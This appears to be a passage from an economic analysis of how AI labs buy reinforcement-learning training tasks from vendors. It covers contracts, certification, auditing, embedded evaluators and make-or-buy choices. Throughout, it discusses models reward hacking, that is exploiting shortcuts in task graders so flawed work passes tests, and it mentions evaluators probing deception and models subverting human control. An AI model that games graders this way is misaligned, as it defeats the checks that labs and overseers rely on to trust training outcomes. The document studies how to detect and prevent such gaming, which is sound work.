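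0.9 × $150,000 / (1 − 0.9) = $1.35 million.

The lab can then credibly promise a bonus of $320,000 a batch, as large as the batch holdback above. If the relationship has only a 60% chance of continuing each quarter, its future value to the lab is about $176,000, and the vendor shouldn't believe the promise. The value is also only $180,000 if the relationship is certain to continue but the vendor's advantage over the next best one is just $20,000 a quarter. A lab that makes its vendors interchangeable therefore makes its own promises less credible and its vendors less afraid of losing its orders.

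The vendor usually doesn't know how good the lab's alternatives are. Halac shows that a buyer with the bargaining power has a reason to understate them. The seller then overestimates how much the buyer values the relationship and works hard for a large promised bonus, which the buyer doesn't pay. For example, a lab might tell a vendor that it hopes to work together for years while planning to build its own tasks next quarter. A vendor can protect itself by asking for smaller bonuses more often, so it finds out early whether the lab keeps its word. If the seller has the bargaining power, the buyer prefers to exaggerate its alternatives to get a better deal.

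A lab can combine formal and informal terms. Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, writes that almost all contracts rely on both outside enforcement and self-enforcement. The contract could let the lab withhold a modest part of the payment if it finds reproducible exploits, and the lab could use bonuses and larger orders to reward quality it can't prove. The withheld payment and the informal rewards could then each be smaller than if either had to deter skimping alone.

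#### What a few large buyers can add

Most environment vendors have three customers or fewer, so losing one can cost them a third of their sales or more. This makes a lab's threat to leave a strong one, even if the lab never tells the others why it left. But labs can also use this dependence to demand lower prices, and a vendor that makes no profit has little to lose when a lab leaves.

A lab that buys from many vendors has a reputation of its own to protect. Suppose it buys $1 million of tasks a quarter from each of 12 vendors and keeps one vendor's $320,000 holdback on an invented claim. If the other 11 hear of it and raise their prices by 5%, the lab pays an extra $550,000 every quarter. This deterrent depends on vendors being free to talk about disputes, so a confidentiality clause that covers disputes would weaken their protection.

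Anthropic seems to have closer relationships with its vendors. Kourabi and Patel report that it often gives new vendors exclusive contracts, sometimes with advice on building environments, and they believe it has built a platform for dealing with vendors. Exclusive contracts also cost more, which can make the lab a more valuable customer, although much of the higher price makes up for sales the vendor gives up to other labs. Neither Anthropic nor its vendors have said whether future orders or bonuses depend on the hidden quality of earlier tasks.

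A promised bonus is also more credible coming from a central data team than from an individual researcher. A researcher who signs a contract for one team may move to another project before the vendor has earned the bonus, and the successor may not know about it. A central data team can record each vendor's defects and what the lab promised in return, and it is more likely to still be there when the next payment is due.

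## Could an independent certifier vouch for training tasks?

A lab that records defects in each vendor's tasks usually keeps that record to itself. An independent certifier could inspect tasks and publish the results, so that every buyer has the same information.

A certifier could also spare labs from duplicating work. A four-hour search for shortcuts in each of 500 tasks costs $300,000. If four labs buy the same tasks and each pays for its own search, they spend $1.2 million, while a certifier would search once. This saves nothing when a vendor sells its tasks to only one lab.

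A public record of the certifier's findings would help new buyers most. Suppose the certifier attacks 100 random tasks from each vendor every quarter and catches 35% of the hackable ones. Over a year, it should find about three hackable tasks from a vendor if 2% of its tasks are hackable, and 14 if 10% are. A lab that avoided every vendor with seven or more hackable tasks on record would misjudge either of these two vendors less than 3% of the time, without inspecting any tasks itself.

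### Why a certifier may reveal very little

A certifier that sells certificates to vendors may earn a good income while telling buyers little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that in some markets a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard, and can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

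*Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) helps explain this with a simple model. Suppose vendors have already made their tasks and know what each is worth, with values spread evenly from $0 to $2,000. The certifier charges $1,000 a task and gives a certificate to anyone who pays, without testing anything. Labs assume that tasks without a certificate are worthless, so every vendor except the worst buys certificates. The average certified task is worth $1,000, so labs pay $1,000, and all of it goes to the certifier. Even a vendor whose tasks are worth $2,000 gains nothing by refusing, because labs would assume its tasks were worthless.

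In practice, vendors also choose how carefully to work. *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries* studies that case and finds that a monopoly certifier gives noisy signals of quality. Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they learn about quality.

Celik and Strausz's main result is more worrying for training tasks. Sellers in their model only partly know the quality of what they sell, much as a vendor knows how much checking it did but not which shortcuts it missed. The certifier can get sellers to reveal what they know by offering certificates at different prices, and it can run tests that produce new information. A monopoly certifier draws out as much of what sellers know as it can but restricts testing, even when tests cost nothing. This is because more informative tests are worth most to strong sellers, who are more likely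 to pass them. If the certifier included such tests in the cheap certificate meant for weak sellers, strong sellers would want that certificate too, and the certifier would have to charge less for the one meant for them.

In the paper's running example, the certifier runs no informative tests. Labs would then learn which vendors believed they had been careful, but not where the remaining shortcuts were. Labs that want a useful certificate should therefore specify the tests themselves.

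A certifier could also take bribes. Strausz (2005), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, found that a certifier needs high fees to stay honest, possibly higher than a monopolist would charge if nobody offered bribes. Without high fees, it would lose little future income if buyers stopped trusting it.

Suppose a careless vendor can sell 500 hackable tasks at $2,000 each with a certificate, and none without it. The tasks cost $200 each to make, so the vendor could pay a bribe of up to $900,000. If the certifier has a 50% chance of exposure two quarters later and a quarterly discount factor of 0.9, accepting the bribe costs it

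0.5 × 0.9² × π / (1 − 0.9) = 4.05π,

where π is its quarterly profit from honest work. It refuses the largest bribe only if π is at least $222,000. A certifier that inspects 20 such orders a quarter needs a profit of $22 a task, but one that inspects two needs $222. Strausz also found economies of scale, which favour a single large certifier.

This makes Lizzeri's remedy of competition risky. It may push certifiers to reveal more, but it also lowers their fees, which makes bribes more tempting. It would help if labs could repeat the certifier's tests, because false reports would be more likely to be exposed. With a 90% chance of exposure, the certifier in the example would need a quarterly profit of only $123,000 to make refusing a bribe worthwhile.

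### What happened when auditors stopped working for polluters

The best evidence on how to keep inspectors honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire private auditors, who measure emissions in three seasons each year and report to the state regulator. The rules already included safeguards. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Yet plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, and the price was often below the cost of taking the readings.

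Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half the plants, chosen at random, continued to pick and pay their own auditors. For the other half, the experiment made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
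- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the repeat checks.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported readings as below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. For particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit when 59% did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%, or 23 percentage points. Plants responded to the more honest audits by reducing their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made most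 of the reductions.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors. But the researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The only evidence that the accuracy pay helped on its own is non-experimental.

A similar scheme for training tasks would pay inspectors from a pool and assign them to vendors at random. The repeat checks would need to change, though, because a second search for shortcuts may miss the same flaws as the first, whereas a second pollution reading shows whether the first was accurate.

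Suppose 50 of 500 tasks are hackable. An inspector approves the tasks, then a second team rechecks 100 of them and spots 35% of the flaws in that sample. If the inspector approved everything without looking, the second team finds 3.5 flaws on average. If the inspector searched honestly, spotted 35% of the flaws and had them repaired, the second team finds 2.3. The difference is too small to base an inspector's pay on.

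Planting flaws would work better. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) to change something at random and see whether the inspector reports it. If the pool's managers secretly added 20 hackable tasks to the order, an inspector who didn't look would find none of them, while an honest one would find seven on average and would almost always find at least one.

#### Credit ratings

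Companies that issue bonds often choose and pay the agency that rates them, so the agency has a reason to please the company, as auditors in Gujarat did. Duflo and colleagues describe two studies that suggest this distorts ratings. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's surveillance team judged bundles of debt more accurately than its business-oriented rating team. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

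Stahl and Strausz (2017) also give an argument for letting the seller pay. When sellers can buy certification, a buyer can suspect that a seller without it has something to hide. When buyers pay, they can't infer anything about quality from a missing certificate. Buyer-paid certification also gives the certifier a reason to keep the market opaque.

A pool could keep the advantage of seller-paid certification. Vendors would decide whether to apply and would pay into the pool, but they could not choose their inspector or withhold a bad result.

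### What would a task certificate have to contain?

For the task about the online shop's discount bug, a certifier could honestly report who tried to cheat the tests and how hard they tried, but could not guarantee that cheating is impossible.

| Entry | Why buyers need it |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the files | Later edits can open new gaps in the tests |
| Definition of a hackable task | Audits with different definitions reach very different results |
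| Models used and their instructions | Some models find far more exploits than others |
| Access to the grader and the internet | Both make cheating easier |
| Number of rollouts per task | A short search misses rare shortcuts |
| Exploits found, and tests after repair | A task can have several exploits, and repairs can reject correct work |
| Date and expiry | Newer models find new exploits |

A certifier would first need a definition of what it is certifying. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because the companies don't make standard safety claims that an auditor could verify or disprove. Training tasks are easier to audit than the loss-of-control risks that concern Cotra. If a fake repair passes the tests but leaves the discount bug in place, anyone with the files can confirm it.

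How much a clean result proves depends on the number of rollouts. If a model finds no shortcut in n independent rollouts, the certifier can be 95% confident that this model's chance of finding one is below about 3/n per rollout. After 300 clean rollouts, that limit is 1%. A shortcut the model finds in 1% of rollouts would still probably appear during training. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 rollouts, or $300 to $3,000 per task at Redwood Research's prices, which can exceed the price of the task. The certifier can search more cheaply by telling the model to cheat.

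#### Why a stronger model can void it

If a certifier had used Claude Sonnet 4 to attack the 49 tasks in Rajan's audit, it would have approved 38 of them. By the same broad measure, Claude Sonnet 5.5 could on average hack at least 17 of those 38. A certificate should therefore expire after a fixed period, such as three months, or when a clearly stronger model comes out.

Renewal can be cheap if the certifier automates it. At the 3 cents per task that Rajan paid, repeating a quick attack on 500 tasks costs $15. People still have to confirm new exploits and repair the graders.

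The harder problem is that a lab may use the tasks to train a model stronger than any public one. The certificate would then be out of date for that lab on the day it was issued. To avoid this, the certifier would need access to the lab's unreleased model or another model at least as good at finding shortcuts.

The certifier also needs the tasks, including their graders and reference solutions. It would then know the secrets of several labs, as an auditor who works in them would, and its collection of exploits would attract thieves.

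### Open hubs and outside assessors

No public scheme certifies purchased training tasks in this way. The closest arrangements are public collections, whose tasks anyone can inspect, and outside assessors, who work inside labs under confidentiality rules.

Developers can share environments on Prime Intellect's hub, and users can read the code of the open ones, run models in them and look for exploits. Free audit tools work with the hub's format. People inspecting open releases have found flaws, such as Xiaomi's leaked Git histories, but nobody is obliged to inspect or repair public environments.

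Labs also can't put their most valuable purchases on a public hub, because rivals could train on them.

#### Assessors at Anthropic

Assessors inside labs have the access that a public hub lacks. Apollo Research, an evaluation company, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside tests of a finished model miss problems that arise earlier in development.

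Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators inside access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The six-person team has company equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what belongs in them.

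Those redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, accepted in a December letter to a British parliamentary committee that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work. A task certificate with similar redactions might give a vendor's overall result but leave out which models attacked the tasks and what they found. Another lab would then struggle to judge whether the result applied to its own model.

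#### Assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI chose four organisations for its first assessments, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November 2026. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) lists four questions, including whether training gives models an incentive to subvert human control. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with access to model checkpoints and training rollouts, according to OpenAI's description in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

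The fourth pilot has the most detailed terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, on OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and reward hacking. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI supplies the computing power and must approve the staff. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

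Critics consider these arrangements too weak. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but writes that the programme doesn't meet chief executive Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar complaints from safety researchers. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that METR has close social ties to Anthropic and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

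Compared with Gujarat, the main weakness is that labs still choose their assessors. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that there is no established system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see or report. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is targeting 15 December for a proposal on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

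#### Do the assessors inspect purchased tasks?

The announced scopes concern models' behaviour and the labs' safeguards, and none singles out tasks bought from vendors. METR's work on OpenAI's largest training run comes closest. If that run includes purchased tasks, METR could see a model exploiting one of them. Apollo Research could find the same problem when it studies what training rewards. In a passage that Gyges quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that outside evaluators would help assess "training pipelines and processes". That could include purchased tasks, but it doesn't commit anyone to checking them.

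Even if the assessors find faulty tasks, vendors and other buyers may never hear about them. The assessors report on the lab, and Anthropic includes training information in the commercially sensitive facts it can't share publicly. METR works inside both labs but would need permission to tell the vendor or the other lab about a flaw. If the labs agreed to release only the vendor's name, the number of tasks tested and the number found hackable, they would create a useful public record without exposing trajectories.

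### Why labs may prefer their own tests

A lab would have to repeat much of a certifier's work anyway. It needs trial rollouts to see whether a task is the right difficulty for its model, and it can search the same rollouts for shortcuts. At 10 cents to $1 per rollout, running 64 rollouts on each of 500 tasks costs $3,200 to $32,000, at most about 3% of a $1 million order. The lab also has the model whose behaviour in training matters most to it.

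Secrecy is another reason for a lab to check tasks itself. The lab can keep its tasks and exploits on its own computers, and it doesn't have to tell competitors which vendors are good. If a public certificate attracted those competitors to a careful vendor, the vendor might raise its price or have less time for the lab's orders.

Certification could save a lab more on expert searches for flaws than on rollouts, because the searches cost far more. But the lab would skip its own search only if it trusted that the certifier's experts had looked as hard as its own would. Checking how many deliberately planted flaws the certifier's experts found could provide some evidence of that.

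Smaller labs have more to gain from certification because they may lack both a strong model for finding exploits and enough experts to confirm them. New vendors that can't yet point to satisfied customers also have more to gain. Certificates could help both groups most when they cover expensive environments that several labs buy, such as a $300,000 copy of Slack. A certifier could check whether the software resets properly between rollouts and whether a model can tamper with the records that graders read. These checks wouldn't require seeing the tasks that each lab later orders for the environment.

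## When should a lab build its own tasks?

A lab that has to test every task it buys anyway could write the tasks itself. Economists have studied this choice, known as make or buy, since Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why firms produce some things and buy others. For training tasks, the choice depends largely on who controls the grader.

### Who gets to change the grader?

Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, observes that all complex contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee everything that might happen. The gaps do little harm when buyer and seller can easily replace each other. They do more harm when one side has invested in something that loses value outside the relationship, because each side can then exploit the other's dependence when something unexpected happens. Williamson therefore expects firms to buy generic goods and to make for themselves the things that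 need specialised investments and frequent unplanned changes. By 2006 researchers had published more than 800 tests of this theory, and Williamson reports that they broadly support it.

Any lab can use an hour of a lawyer's time, but a grader is more specialised. It has to run on the lab's software, and someone may have to change it whenever a model finds a new shortcut.

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) defines ownership as the right to decide everything that a contract leaves open. If a publisher unexpectedly wants a second print run, the owner of the printing press decides whether it happens. If a vendor hosts the online-shop environment and keeps the source code, a lab that finds a gap in the tests has to ask the vendor to close it. If the lab had bought the files with the right to change them, it could add a test itself the same day. Buying that right gives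 the lab part of the benefit of building in-house.

But a party that gives up ownership has less reason to invest. Grossman and Hart illustrate this with insurance agents. Agents who owned their client lists accounted for about 65% of premiums in property and casualty insurance but only 12% in life insurance. Renewals of car or fire insurance depend more on the agent's service, so protecting agents from losing their clients to the insurer matters more. Similarly, a vendor has a reason to keep improving an environment if it can sell the improved version to other labs, which it can't do if one lab takes all the rights.

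### A vendor that saves on testing its graders

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) analyzes when a government should run a service, such as a prison, instead of contracting it out. Its model also fits a vendor whose contract requires a second person to review each grader but can't specify how thoroughly.

The vendor's manager can look for savings, for example by replacing an expert's four-hour search for shortcuts with a quick checklist. Let e be the effort put into finding savings, c(e) the money saved and b(e) the damage to the lab, all in dollars per task. The manager can also put effort i into a better tool for attacking graders, which is worth β(i) to the lab after costs. The best choice for the two sides together maximises

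c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i.

The vendor can introduce the checklist without asking, so it keeps all the savings and ignores the damage. To earn anything from the better tool, it has to negotiate a higher price, and the model assumes that the two sides split the gain equally. The vendor therefore maximises

c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i.

An employee of the lab needs the lab's approval for both changes, and the lab takes the damage into account. But the lab could also carry out part of the employee's idea with someone else. If λ is the share of an idea's value that depends on the employee, the employee gets half of that share and maximises

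(λ/2) × [c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i.

The vendor cuts costs too much, while the employee does too little both to cut costs and to improve quality. Which is worse depends on how much the vendor's savings damage the quality of the tasks.

For example, let c(e) = 2√(300e), β(i) = 2√(100i) and λ = 0.5. The vendor then saves $600 a task, the price of four expert hours, regardless of the damage. If skipping the search raises the hackable share from 2% to 10% and a hackable task loses $2,000 in value, the damage is $160, or 27 cents per dollar saved. If the share rises from 10% to 70%, the damage is $1,200, or $2 per dollar saved.

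| Damage per dollar saved | Joint gain per task with a vendor | Joint gain per task in-house |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $375 | $175 |
| $0.27 | $215 | $114 |
| $0.50 | $75 | $77 |
| $0.75 | −$75 | $52 |
| $2.00 | −$825 | $44 |

Buying is better in this example as long as each dollar saved does less than about 50 cents of damage. In the last row, the lab simply rejects the checklist. (Hart and colleagues assume that damage never exceeds savings, but note that the other case is easy to analyse.)

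They also describe ESMOR, a company that cut costs in this way while running a detention centre in New Jersey for the US immigration service. It won the contract with a low bid that assumed low wages. The contract specified what types of workers to hire, but it allowed ESMOR to hire former warehouse guards. ESMOR did break the contract by giving guards too little training. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. A task vendor could similarly satisfy a clause requiring "experienced reviewers" by hiring programmers who had never tried to cheat a test.

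Building in-house isn't always better when the potential damage is large. Hart and colleagues think governments should buy weapons from private firms, because a contract can specify how a weapon must perform and the firms have strong reasons to innovate. But they think governments should conduct foreign policy themselves, because their wishes change too often to be set out in a contract.

The model assumes that both sides can see quality even though they can't prove it in court. That assumption fits training tasks poorly, because a lab often can't see that a grader is hackable. The lab may therefore also approve an employee's harmful checklist.

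### What labs build and what they still buy

A founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" as labs built their own data teams. Barber and Denain give three reasons for this: labs avoid paying vendors' margins, keep their training priorities confidential, and already have the expertise in some fields, such as AI research.

The first reason is strongest for labs that need many similar tasks. At Mercor's margin of about $660 on a $2,000 task, an in-house team that costs $2 million a year on top of the experts' pay has to produce about 3,000 tasks a year before it is cheaper than buying from the vendor.

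Labs still buy because vendors can staff a project faster. One founder said, "They have the guys." Vendors can also reach people whom a lab would struggle to hire. For one of Mercor's legal environments, lawyers from firms such as Latham & Watkins wrote scenarios based on real projects and outlined the messages, emails and files that belonged in each, as Foody explained in the Sequoia Capital talk. The vendor Invisible Technologies argues that in-house teams can build coding and mathematics environments but can't hire enough people to cover healthcare, law, finance and dozens of other fields. Invisible has an obvious interest in saying so, but the arithmetic supports it. If a lab wants 100 tasks in each of 40 professions, and each task takes ten hours, it needs half a year's work from one expert per profession. A lab that employed all 40 would have nothing for them to do for the rest of the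 year, while a vendor can share them among several customers.

Reports from 2026 show labs building more tasks in-house. In January, Kourabi and Patel wrote that OpenAI was building its own team to rely less on Surge, Mercor and Handshake, and that xAI had been hiring its own "AI tutors" since it launched. They also believe that companies buy defunct startups just to turn the startups' private code into training tasks. OpenAI has recruited bankers directly in a programme called Project Mercury, which an executive quoted by The Deep View took as a sign of vertical integration. *字节AI数据部门“升咖”，但还是没有交给科学家* (字母榜, 2026) reports that in August ByteDance made AI data a top-level department alongside its model research unit, Seed.

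Poor vendor quality may give Chinese labs another reason to build their own tasks. In *The data industry is still immature*, tomwong001 reports that these labs find vendors' quality relatively poor and usually prefer to build environments themselves. This account is second-hand, and Chinese labs clearly buy a lot from vendors too.

In-house teams have not replaced vendors, as Mercor's growth shows. Sacra's *Labs Internalize Data Operations* notes that Anthropic trains on a mix of third-party data, work by paid contractors and data it generates itself. Some vendors have started to employ experts instead of hiring them by the project. Handshake AI has about 800 full-time experts, according to Huxiu.

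### Do employees write sounder tasks?

An employee can leave the same gap in the shop task's tests that a contractor can. If a manager counts finished tasks and sets a deadline, employees also have a reason to skip checking for shortcuts. Grossman and Hart conclude that integration shifts the incentives for such behaviour without removing them. Williamson likewise warns that when a firm takes over a supplier, carelessness is noticed late and is hard to prove. OpenAI, which has more resources than almost any vendor, has acknowledged faulty tasks in its training.

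Employees also have less reason to control costs. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* argues that public managers have weak incentives because they lack control rights and have softer budgets. A lab's data team may similarly get more money if it overspends, whereas a startup may go bankrupt.

Building tasks in-house changes what their author can see, because labs keep trajectories secret from vendors but can show them to employees. Grossman and Hart assume that integration by itself makes nothing new observable, since a firm can audit a separate company as thoroughly as its own subsidiary. That would hold here if labs showed vendors every trajectory, which they could do in principle. A vendor can miss a shortcut in ten trial rollouts if it appears in only 2% of attempts. The same shortcut should turn up about six times in 320 training rollouts, and an author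 with access to the records can search for it.

The author can then repair the task while training continues, as the *Avalon-M1* team did. With a vendor, the lab would have to remove sensitive details from each report, send it, wait for the repair and test the new version. If this takes two weeks, a flaw that appears in the second half of a four-week run won't be fixed until the run has ended. The lab can withdraw the task in the meantime, but then the model doesn't learn the skill the task was meant to teach.

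Managers can also move an author whose graders look suspicious to other work without having to prove a defect.

A lab gets these benefits only if the people who write the tasks work together with the people who train the model. seanzcai writes that in-house data teams can create friction with researchers, which is a large part of why many labs leave data budgets with the researchers. If an in-house team hands over its tasks and never sees the model's trajectories on them, the lab pays the team's salaries but gets few of the benefits.

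### Keeping the grader and buying the content

A lab can also build the environment and grader itself and buy the content of the tasks. For the online shop, the lab would build one copy of the shop and one program that calculates the correct total for any order. Contractors would add pricing bugs and write the customers' complaints. The program would grade each repair by trying thousands of random orders, reloads and discount codes.

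This makes thorough checking much cheaper. With a shared grader, the lab could spend 200 hours attacking the program and half an hour on each of 500 tasks, for $67,500. Searching 500 separate graders would cost $300,000. A flaw in the program would affect all 500 tasks, but rollouts on any of them could expose it, and one repair would fix them all.

According to seanzcai, some labs already work roughly like this, with their own environments and orders for content that fits their specifications. Anthropic is known for buying raw data, except when a vendor has a new kind of environment, in which case it seeks exclusive rights.

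Labs can also have a vendor's contractors work on the lab's own platform. OpenAI has a private platform for contractors called Feather, and Mercor's contractors worked on it, according to ajing (2026), a blogger who summarised press reports on the Mercor breach. Under Grossman and Hart's theory, such a contractor would differ little from an employee, because OpenAI owns the tools.

A lab that divides the work can still get bad content. If a contractor supplies a wrong answer, as happened with many FrontierMath problems, even a grader that works perfectly will reward the wrong result.

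The grader is also hard to separate from the content when only an expert can recognise good work. Suppose a model has to write a memo on the risks in a merger. A programmer who turns a lawyer's notes into a grader may reward any memo that mentions the right clauses, even one that gets them wrong. seanzcai argues that people without expertise in such fields should not shape the rewards at all. Some labs that own their environments still order scoring rubrics and reward functions from vendors, which leaves the part that is hardest to check outside the lab.

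As a compromise, the lawyer could write examples of good and bad memos, and the lab could build the grader from them. The lawyer would then score 40 new memos, including some by a model told to cheat, without seeing the grader's scores. Wherever the lawyer's and grader's scores differ, the lawyer and the programmer would find out why before the lab trains on the task.

### Working with the company whose software is simulated

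For tasks that take place in a commercial product, the product's maker may be a better partner than a vendor. Barber and Denain list Anthropic's partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI's partnerships with Shopify and Stripe for shopping. They don't know the exact terms but think the product companies often help create environments or tasks. Some software makers also build their own. ServiceNow has WorkArena and BrowserGym, according to Sacra.

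A software maker knows how its product handles unusual cases, which a vendor has to guess when it builds a copy. It also earns its money from the software, so it has little to gain from skipping checks to deliver more tasks. But knowing a product doesn't make someone good at spotting reward hacking, and *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* reports weaknesses in WorkArena's graders. A software maker might also leave out tasks in which an agent moves a customer's data to a competitor.

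The lab also depends on the software maker's continued cooperation. Amazon has sued Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocks most AI agents from its site. Google has tightened limits on automated access to products such as Gmail, which makes them harder to copy. Google DeepMind has an advantage because Google owns Gmail, Docs and Sheets. But Kourabi and Patel think internal politics have delayed its use of them for training.

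### Choosing for a particular task

A lab can decide whether to build a task itself by considering how hard the grader is to check, how rare the required expertise is, and how much the task would reveal about the lab's plans.

| Grader | Expertise | Goal | Best choice | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Available from vendors | Not secret | Buy the finished task | Matching invoices to bank payments, where a program can recalculate every total |
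| Hard to check | Already in the lab | Secret | Build in-house | Speeding up the code that trains a new model |
| Hard to check | Rare | Not secret | Keep the grader and buy the content | Finding the risks in a merger's documents |
| Hard to check | Mostly at the software's maker | Not secret | Work with that company | Planning and recording an experiment in Benchling |
| Hard to check | Rare | Secret | Hire experts directly | Building financial models for an unannounced banking product |

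If the goal is secret, the lab should usually build even an easily checked task in-house. An exclusive contract stops the vendor from selling the task to competitors, but the vendor still learns what the lab wants.

How hard a grader is to check depends on the lab as well as the task. In the example based on Hart and colleagues' model, a vendor that skips its search does $2 of damage for every dollar it saves, so the lab should build in-house. If the lab's own attacks improve enough to catch 80% of the additional hackable tasks before training, at little cost, the damage falls to 40 cents per dollar saved, and buying becomes the better choice. A lab should reconsider the decision whenever it gets a model that is better at finding shortcuts.
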